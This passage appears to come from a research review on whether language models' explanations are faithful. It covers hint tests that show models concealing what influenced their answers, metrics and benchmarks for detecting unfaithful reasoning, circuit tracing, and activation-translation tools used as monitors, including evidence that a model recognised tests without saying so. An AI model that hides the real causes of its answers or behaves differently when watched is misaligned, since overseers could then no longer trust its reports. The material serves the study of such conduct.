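Researchers can plant a cause here too, and check whether the text mentions it. The procedure in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) is typical:

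1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

A model's faithfulness rate is the share of these influenced cases in which its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported rates of 39% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young tested 12 models with publicly available parameters on 498 questions and found rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, and Young attributes the difference from the earlier 39% to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a different standard for what counts as acknowledgement.

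The result is a rate for a model under test conditions. Most real prompts contain no planted hint, so the test cannot score the written reasoning people receive. Even within the test, one changed answer is weak evidence that the hint caused the change. Young ran each question once with each hint, and a model with no clearly favored answer may switch after any change in wording. If it switched at random among the three other options, it would choose the hinted one a third of the time.

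The acknowledgment rate also doesn't measure how often a model follows hints. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7% of the hints it followed and Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3%, but Qwen followed more than twice as many. Each model was given 2,490 questions with a hint in words. Despite its higher acknowledgment rate, Qwen followed the hint without acknowledging it on about 415 questions, compared with about 369 for Seed.

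Results also depend on the type of hint. The 12 models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier choice. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models with a measure that requires more than a mention of the cue. All 15 scored higher when the cue was explicit than when it was implicit, and higher when it came in the user's message than when a software tool returned it. An agent that reads many documents may therefore reveal less about what influenced it than a test with hints in the user's message would suggest.

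Results also depend on which text an evaluator reads. Many models write long reasoning and then a short reply to the user. In a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, against 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The prompt only told models to select one answer, so the short replies may have left out all reasons, though Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. Either way, evaluators cannot assume that a good rate for the reasoning also holds for explanations in the replies.

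The hint test may also become less useful as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that stronger models increasingly ignore planted hints, which leaves few cases to examine where a hint influenced the answer. The models in Young's study still followed between 20% and 45% of hints on average.

### Three classifiers on the same texts

A person or a program has to decide whether a text acknowledges the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced cases. The first searches for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second adds a panel of three language models, which vote on the texts where the search finds nothing. The third is a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4. The panel and Sonnet must judge whether the answer depends on the hint, so neither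 counts a passing mention as acknowledgment.

| Cases | Phrase search | Search and panel | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the search and panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. (The overall figure for the phrase search is doubtful, because the paper's own breakdown by type of hint averages about 82%.)

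For a single text, the important question is how often two classifiers give the same verdict. The search and panel agreed with Sonnet on 73.1% of cases. Two classifiers that accept most texts will often agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here chance alone would produce about 63% agreement, so κ is only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Three types of hint show how differently the averages and the individual verdicts can behave:

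| Hint | Search and panel | Sonnet | Accepted only by search and panel | Accepted only by Sonnet | Cases | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 2,034 | 0.06 |
| Hidden data with the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 1,531 | 0.36 |
| What the automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 2,829 | 0.42 |

For the grader hints, the two classifiers disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 texts, almost one in five, but their averages differ by only 2.9 percentage points because the disagreements in one direction nearly cancel those in the other. Young concludes that the choice of classifier barely matters for these hints, which is true of the average but not of the verdicts on individual texts.

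Young argues that the classifiers disagree because they measure different things. For example, a text might mention that the professor suggested B, then give chemical reasoning that also arrives at B. The phrase search accepts this text because it mentions the hint, but Sonnet rejects it because it presents the answer as the result of independent work. Sonnet's verdict seems better for judging whether the text's account is true, since the model gave a different answer without the hint. The mention could still help an auditor who only wants a warning that something may have influenced the model.

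This explains the professor hints well, but not all the disagreement. In 722 cases, the search found nothing and the panel rejected the text, but Sonnet accepted it under the same instructions as the panel. Some of these differences must come from the judges themselves or from how much of the text they saw, since the panel read only the first 4,000 characters. A verdict on a single text is therefore likely to be somewhat noisy even after the evaluator has chosen a definition.

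### Can a text be faithful without mentioning the hint?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test's central assumption, that a text which leaves out an influential hint is unfaithful. The objection runs roughly as follows:

1. A faithful explanation has to describe the reasoning that led to the answer, but it does not have to list everything that set this reasoning off.
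2. A hint can change the answer by changing the written reasoning, which then produces the answer.
3. So a text can describe the reasoning correctly without mentioning the hint.

There is evidence for the second premise. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) cites the earlier paper as showing that hints can act through the chain of thought even when the model never mentions them. In its own example, Llama-3.1-8B got an algebra problem wrong without help, but when given a hint towards the right answer, it wrote a coherent derivation of that answer without mentioning the hint. If the hint only led the model to try a better approach, the derivation may be a fair account of how it solved the problem.

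The objection is weaker for tests like Young's, in which every hint points to a wrong option. An argument for a wrong answer usually contains a mistake, and the hint may be why the model accepted the mistake. A reader who sees only the argument will think the model made an ordinary error.

The first premise is a choice about what information the text should give its reader. Someone checking the algebra needs the steps, but someone who wants to know whether a professor's opinion or an applicant's race affected the decision will be misled by a text that omits that influence, even if every step in it is accurate. The objection therefore shows that omitting a cause does not always make a text unfaithful, but the hint test still correctly identifies texts that omit one.

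A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on its answer, so mentioning the hint does not make a text faithful. For this reason, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which tries to make models acknowledge hints more often, also reports how often they use a hint and how often they use it without mentioning it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared acknowledgement with an internal measure of a cue's influence and found a correlation of 0.006. It used only 30 texts, chosen partly because that influence was high, so this does not show that the two are unrelated.

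### A benchmark for single texts

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well detectors judge the faithfulness of individual texts. A detector receives a question and the model's chain of thought, and labels the text faithful or unfaithful. The benchmark contains over 1,000 labelled texts, more than 300 of them unfaithful, from four models answering questions about logic, general facts, mathematics and biology.

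They tested eleven detectors, including two simple baselines. Five detectors alter the text or the order of the options and check whether the answer changes, and two track the probabilities the model assigns to words. The last two ask another language model for a verdict, either step by step or on the whole text. The whole-text judge was usually the best. The table shows its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that really are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful texts it flags, on a scale from 0 to 100:

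| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.7 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 54.7 |
| General facts | 69.7 | 76.1 | 52.6 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics | 67.8 | 73.3 | 54.5 | 41.6 |
| Biology | 79.2 | 69.2 | 50.6 | 42.5 |

If both shares are equal, a score of 79.2 means that about one in five flagged texts is faithful and the judge misses about one in five unfaithful texts. At 41.6, more than half of the flagged texts are faithful and the judge misses more than half of the unfaithful ones.

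Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more deceptively plausible texts, which would explain the lower scores for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. That may be part of the reason, but F1 also falls when unfaithful texts are rarer. On the mathematics questions, random guessing scored 37.4 for Llama and only 13.6 for Gemini, so the task was harder for any detector on Gemini's texts, whatever their style.

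### What the labels rest on

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that no one could observe the internal reasoning behind these texts, so they relied on visible signs instead. Two annotators with expertise in language models looked for reasoning that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance or that had gaps or contradictions. The most common sign was a skipped step, which appeared in 24% of the unfaithful texts, followed by one-sided attention to the chosen answer, which appeared in 20%.

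Skipped steps and contradictions in written reasoning are weak evidence of unfaithfulness. A model may leave out a step because it also skipped that step internally, in which case the written reasoning is accurate on that point. It may contradict itself because its reasoning changed partway through. In one published example, a model asked what "coma" originally stood for explains that the word comes from Greek and correctly concludes that it never stood for anything. The annotators marked the response as unfaithful because it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, although the conclusion follows fairly naturally from the word's origin.

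The annotators agreed closely, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.97, but this was after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. The published evaluation prompt for language models describes the same two kinds of unfaithfulness that the annotators looked for. A judge given such a prompt may score well by applying the annotators' criteria, whether or not these criteria identify unfaithful texts. Jacovi and Goldberg raised a similar concern when they argued against using human judgement to test faithfulness.

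Angdembay and colleagues audited the released labels and found that 233 of the 340 unfaithful texts, or 69%, led to wrong answers. The counts in the benchmark's own paper imply 52%, so the share depends on the version of the data. Among texts with wrong answers, 45% were labelled unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with right answers. Models may well be less faithful when a problem is too hard for them. Annotators may also be quicker to call reasoning unfaithful when it leads to a wrong answer.

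The audit used AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector ranks a random unfaithful text as more suspicious than a random faithful one:

| Detector | All texts | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Knowing whether the answer is wrong | 0.703 | – | – |

On the full set, someone who knew only which answers were wrong would have done almost as well as the judge. Most of the texts labelled unfaithful came with wrong answers, and on wrong answers none of the automatic metrics did detectably better than chance.

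One popular metric removes each step of the reasoning in turn and measures how much the probability of the answer changes, assuming that a faithful text contains steps the answer depends on. Its AUROC was 0.349, clearly worse than guessing, which means it tended to rank texts labelled unfaithful above those labelled faithful. Angdembay and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model that can solve a problem will find the answer even with a step missing. The lender's formula has the same feature, since removing low income alone leaves X's score unchanged. Doubtful labels cannot fully explain the result, because the metric also scored below chance on texts that the researchers had produced with hints, where the labels came from an experiment and not from human judgement.

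Other detectors for single texts compare the writing with the model's internal computation. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) does this, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does it using circuits.

### Testing the metrics on edited models

If human labels are unreliable, researchers can instead build cases where they know which explanation is faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this by editing the facts stored in a model. One edited model treats Rihanna as a researcher and another treats her as a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because she is a researcher" is faithful only to the first model.

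A good metric, applied to the first model, should give the researcher explanation a higher score than the lawyer explanation. The share of pairs in which it does so is the metric's causal diagnosticity:

D = share of pairs with score(faithful explanation) > score(unfaithful explanation)

Guessing would give 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on two models and four tasks, and no metric did significantly better than guessing on every combination. These are some of the results for metrics that apply to chains of thought:

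| Metric | What it does | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Multi-step, Qwen | Multi-step, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the text short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the text with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts an error | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the text | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
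| CC-SHAP | Compares the input words that drive the answer and the text | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

On the same fact-checking task, replacing the text with dots was the best test for one model and the worst for the other. Paraphrasing was the most dependable test, with a diagnosticity significantly above 0.5 in five of eight combinations, but it still ranked more than 40% of pairs wrongly on these tasks. A metric with a diagnosticity of 0.56 is almost useless for deciding which of two explanations of the same answer is faithful.

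The method has its own weaknesses. The main experiments put the new belief into the model's prompt, and the researchers wrote most of the explanations themselves from the edits. They checked each edit by testing whether the supposedly faithful explanation was less surprising to the model than the other one. It nearly always was for fact-checking, but less than half the time for a task about capital cities, so the "known" answers for that task are unreliable. The definition also counts a tie as a failure. Metrics with only yes-or-no outputs tie often, and two of them scored below 0.08 everywhere. Those scores mostly reflect how coarse the metrics are, rather than a tendency to rate unfaithful explanations higher.

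### Faithfulness for a question and for a dataset

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) changes details of the question instead of editing the model or the text. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job and picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still picked the woman in 70% of trials. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

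Their measure compares two numbers for every concept C in a question x:

effect(C) = mean of D( answers to x′ ‖ answers to x ) over versions x′ with C changed

mention(C) = mean share of explanations that imply C mattered, over x and the changed versions

question-level faithfulness = corr( effect(C), mention(C) ) over the concepts in x

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution of answers is from another and is 0 if the two are the same. Dataset-level faithfulness is the mean of the question-level scores. A model scores well if its explanations mostly cite the concepts that have the largest effect on its answers.

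To estimate these quantities, the researchers used a second language model to list the concepts, write the altered questions and decide which concepts each explanation treats as important. They collected 50 responses per question. Because a question may contain only three concepts, they fitted one statistical model to all 30 questions in a dataset instead of calculating each correlation separately. They assumed that similar concepts have effects of similar size and that explanations are similarly faithful across questions in the same dataset.

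One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks which of them is incompetent. For GPT-4o, the estimates were:

| Concept | Effect on the answers | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell, and gave the ambiguity of the question as the reason. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The information about wealth had apparently led it to avoid choosing, but none of its explanations included this influence.

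The plain correlation between the two columns is −0.50, but the reported score is −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28. The statistical model has probably shifted the score towards GPT-4o's dataset-level faithfulness of 0.56. This makes estimates less erratic on average, but the score for this question then partly reflects the other 29 questions.

Question-level faithfulness therefore describes the many explanations a model gave for a question and its variants, not any single explanation. If half of them mentioned the influence of wealth and half omitted it, an honest explanation and a misleading one would share the same score. A score can also be good despite a serious omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question, although wealth had an effect of 0.28 on its answers and only 2% of its explanations cited it.

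The dataset-level scores were between 0.56 and 0.75 for the questions about social bias and between 0.30 and 0.50 for medical exam questions. The older GPT-3.5 had the highest estimated score on both, but the intervals were wide and overlapped. Someone choosing a model should probably pay more attention to which influences its explanations leave out than to these scores. In the bias dataset, GPT-4o's explanations more often left out the effect of its caution, while GPT-3.5's more often left out the effect of social bias, which many users would consider worse.

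Changing one concept at a time also misses the effects of combinations of concepts, as it did with the lender's formula. If a language model reproduced that formula, an explanation citing both X's low income and short credit history would look unfaithful by this measure.

### Do self-explanations help predict the model?

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, who use a simulation test with language models in place of human observers. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict what it will answer for a real case that differs in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. Allowing two features to change lets the test detect some of the combinations that single edits miss. The score is

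normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that explanations remove, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 33%. The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

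An explanation might help only because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations produced a larger gain in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasons that an outsider lacks, but the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, so close to nine-tenths of the benefit did not require the model to explain itself.

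A perfect score is not always possible, because a model that answers the same question differently across runs cannot be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, the highest achievable gain was 77.8% and the measured gain was 35.6%, so the model's inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall from a perfect score.

Results also varied widely around the averages. The gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, and some models' explanations made predictions worse on some datasets. Mayne and colleagues classed between 5% and 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. They note that their measure is an average, which may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

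In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. Each model answered only once, so chance may have played a part, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The explanation looks reasonable on its own, and a reader would need to see the answer to the swapped version to know that the stated principle did not settle the choice.

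## Circuits traced for a single prompt

Researchers can also look for the reason for an output inside the model instead of in what it writes. A circuit is a set of components in a neural network, and the connections between them, that carries out some task. Most published circuits describe how a model does a whole task, such as picking a later year, averaged over many prompts. An attribution graph traces the computation behind just one output on one prompt, so the graph is an individual explanation, and the procedure that produces it is an explanation method.

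### Building the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the version that researchers at the AI company Anthropic use. A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between words, and then a block of artificial neurons transforms it. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, so the method works with a substitute:

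1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the neuron blocks from millions of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as a number ending in 6. The model with features in place of neurons is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Copy its attention patterns into the replacement model, and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the neurons' output.
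3. Draw a node for each word of the prompt, each active feature, each correction (an "error node") and each likely output.
4. Connect the nodes. The strength of a connection is the activity of the source multiplied by its weight on the target, and the connections into a feature add up to its total input.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that matter least to the output. Then group similar features and label the groups by hand.

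Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. In its graph, one path computes the last digit from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9", while other paths estimate the sum. Features near the end combine the digit and the estimate into 95.

Without the corrections, the replacement model often gives a different output from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, using passages whose next word the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Their largest transcoder produced the same next word as the original for half of these passages. The corrections always make the outputs match, so the match is not evidence that a graph is right.

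### How much the graph leaves out

Error nodes have no inputs, so any path that leads back to one stops there. Two scores measure how much of a graph ends this way. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from words or features rather than error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the words of the prompt.

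The replacement score is stricter than completeness because errors accumulate along a path. Suppose an output depends on feature B, B depends on feature A, and A depends on the prompt, and each of the three gets 20% of its input from an error node. Completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or 0.51. On one real prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer had a similar completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Separate transcoders tend to produce longer paths, where errors can enter at more points.

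Removing nodes makes a graph easier to read but lowers its completeness. For one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym, the trade-off was:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in papers are simpler still. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because they often leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting. A good score shown next to a diagram therefore applies to the larger graph.

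A low score can be a warning. In one case, the model refused a request for malware in which the user had scrambled the letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

Other gaps lower neither score. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, when asked which year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. That step depended on attention, and the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. A graph can therefore score well and still omit the step that an auditor most wants to see.

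### Intervening on the model

Even a graph without error nodes could be wrong about the original model, because its features might reach the same result by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change the activity of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. For 36 + 59, they reversed the activity of the "ends in 6" features. This disrupted the path for the last digit but left the path for the size of the sum mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9.

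By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Together, the two results are good evidence that the model handles the last digit and the size separately, but weaker evidence about how it computes the last digit.

The intervention tests are also easier to pass than they may seem. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well below zero to change the output, and they usually reported the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. One feature's effect on the next is almost guaranteed, because the intervention keeps the attention patterns fixed and the graph's connections describe the same fixed calculation, so only effects further down the path really test the graph.

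A failed intervention does not always refute a graph either. If a language model had learned the lender's formula, suppressing only its feature for X's low income would not change the output. To confirm a graph that correctly showed both low income and short credit history, the evaluator would have to suppress both features.

To test how reliable the graphs are in general, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes to the original model and to its corrected replacement. The effects one layer later were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. These averages make it reasonable to treat a graph's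 main paths as serious hypotheses, but checking whether a particular path in X's graph is real still requires an intervention on that path.

### Insight on a quarter of prompts

In a companion paper published in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This fraction is a result about the method, and they could not have found it by checking a single graph.

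Published case studies cannot show how often the method works, because researchers pick them after seeing the graphs. Getting the companion paper's nine case studies would take about 36 attempts if the method worked on 25% of prompts and about 900 if it worked on 1%. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on cases where attention was not the crucial part of the computation.

The figure of a quarter is rough. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so the figure measures something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. It also does not mean that a graph has a one-in-four chance of being correct. Readers usually know when a graph gives no insight. A graph that is satisfying but wrong is more dangerous, and the figure does not measure how common such graphs are.

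A better estimate would need a random sample of prompts and a definition of success fixed in advance. Ameisen and colleagues used 260 randomly sampled passages to calculate average completeness and replacement scores, but those scores measure coverage, not whether anyone could understand the graph. Anthropic has since released its tracing tools and some graphs it had not analysed, so outsiders could attempt a better estimate.

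### Circuits for a whole task

Benchmarks for circuit methods mostly concern tasks, not single prompts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five models. In one part of the benchmark, each method ranks the model's components by importance. The evaluator keeps only the most important ones, measures how well they reproduce the model's behaviour, and repeats this for circuits of different sizes. The score is the area under the curve of these measurements against circuit size. The best scores came from attribution methods and methods that learn which components to switch off.

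The other part concerns where a model represents a given variable. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of transcoders, did no better there than ordinary neurons. This is a reason to doubt that readable features are always the units the model computes with, though it was not a test of attribution graphs.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition based on the benchmark, found that combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Instability turns out to be a large problem. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied it for circuits made of connections, or edges, between components. The effect of an edge on one prompt is

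effect of e = output on x with e set to its value on x′ − output on x

where x′ is an altered version of the prompt x, for instance with a different year. A circuit method averages these effects over many pairs of prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages. Since exact calculation is slow, most of the study used EAP-IG, which approximates the effects with gradients averaged between x and x′, much as Integrated Gradients does for images.

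In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a typical edge varied across prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Each effect is exact for its pair of prompts, so this variation comes from edges mattering more on some prompts than on others, not from measurement error. A circuit for the task can therefore poorly describe what happened on a particular prompt. EAP, a simpler approximation, added so much noise that the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

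Méloux and colleagues then resampled the data 100 times and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average over three models and three tasks was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. Rewording the prompts gave a higher average, 0.80, though that experiment left out one of the tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

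Changing the settings made more difference. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a task about naming a later year, one configuration of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges and another a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, but their outputs differed from the full model's on a similar share of prompts (19% and 20%). An evaluator who checked only how well the circuits reproduced the model would have had no reason to prefer either.

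On a task about identifying the indirect object of a sentence, two configurations found the same six edges but had error rates of 69% and 82%. The likely reason is that they replaced the rest of the network with different values, which is the baseline problem again. Error rates this high also suggest a limit to the study's conclusion, because some of these circuits described the model badly, and instability is less surprising in bad circuits. The study also covered only small models and one family of circuit methods.

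This kind of resampling does not apply to an attribution graph, which uses a single prompt. But the graph depends on the transcoder and the pruning threshold, so an evaluator could redraw it with another transcoder and see which paths remain.

Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024) developed hypothesis tests for a given circuit. The tests check whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Circuits that researchers had built into a model met the criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. Each result applies to one circuit rather than to the method that found it, but it still covers a whole population of prompts. Méloux and colleagues add that the tests take the circuit as fixed, so a circuit could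 pass even if slightly different data would have led to another one.

### Translating internal activity into text

Graphs take a long time to read, and some newer tools describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model for this. One copy receives an activation h, the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one word, and describes it in text. The other receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the numbers as ĥ. Their joint score is

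variance explained = 1 − mean of ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean of ‖h − average h‖²

This score is again R², applied to activations, and the tools in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic explains that reconstruction is used as a proxy for accuracy because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Training therefore rewards a false sentence if it helps the second copy reconstruct the activation.

An evaluator can check a single translation in several ways:

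- Compare it with the prompt. Translations often get details wrong. One named a particular historical chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records but did not mention that source. Claims about general themes were more often true.
- Look at neighbouring words. Claims that recur in the translations of several words were more likely to be true.
- Delete a claim and reconstruct the activation again. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases.
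- Edit the translation, convert both versions back into numbers, and add the difference to the model's activity. If the translation is right, the model's behaviour should change accordingly.

The last check is the most informative because it tests the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the translation to be about a mouse, and the model's ending changed as intended about half the time. That edit might have worked only by making the model more likely to write the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids this objection. The system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the translation made the model give odd numbers more often.

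Comparison with the prompt can only test claims about the prompt. Auditors care most about claims concerning the model's own state, such as "the model suspects a test", and these may have a different error rate. A second method can help check them. In one audit, a code tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph showed the same thing.

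Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated the tool as a whole on tasks with known answers. The translations became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on one task). They also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They translated its activity at 50 random words per response and flagged the response if any translation mentioned being tested. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, but more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its writing. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate of flagged responses or left it unchanged.

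These results show that the measure responds to the right things, but they don't show that it is accurate for a single response. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the translations flagged fewer responses than the model's own written reasoning did. The usefulness of a translation also depends on which layer it comes from. When the researchers audited a model they knew had a hidden objective, translations from near the middle of the network helped an AI investigator find the cause, while translations from a later layer did not mention it.

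Other tools take a question as well as an activation. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar tools and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10% in either direction. The tool can also guess from the question, so an answer that mentions a suspected motive is weaker evidence than a translation that mentions it unprompted. Simpler tools read out individual concepts instead of sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary tests in which an improved version of such a tool more reliably picked out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

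Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work with nearer-term benefits, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic now uses tools that turn internal activity into text as the basis for production monitors, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

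## What developers, auditors and affected people can establish

Developers, auditors and rejected applicants may all ask whether an explanation is right, but they make different decisions and have different access to the model.

| Who | What they want to know | What they can usually see | What answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer choosing a method | Which method will produce the fewest bad letters? | Model and data, with unlimited runs | Tail share on relevant cases |
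| Developer debugging one error | What caused this output? | Model and data, with unlimited runs | Changing the suspected cause and rerunning |
| Auditor judging a provider | Can people rely on this provider's explanations? | Often only inputs, decisions and explanations | Tests of randomly chosen explanations |
| Person contesting a decision | Was this the reason, and what would change the result? | One application, one decision, one letter | A test of that letter by someone with the model |

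### Developers

A developer choosing a method for ten thousand letters can tolerate some uncertainty about each one. The most useful number is the share of unacceptable explanations a method gives for the kinds of applicants the lender refuses. If 2% of one method's explanations are unacceptable and 5% of another's, the developer has to score just under 600 explanations from each method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

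A developer debugging a single output can test its explanation without knowing how reliable the explanation method is. Suppose the lender refuses someone who has held credit for ten years, and the explanation attributes the refusal to a short credit history. The developer can correct the credit history entry and run the model again. If the score drops from 0.60 to 0.10, the wrong entry caused the refusal. Even a method that is often wrong can be useful here, because the explanation only has to suggest a cause worth testing.

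The rerun does not show how many other applicants have the same error in their records. If the developer checks 300 random refusals and finds no other case, the error could still affect up to 1% of refusals, at 95% confidence.

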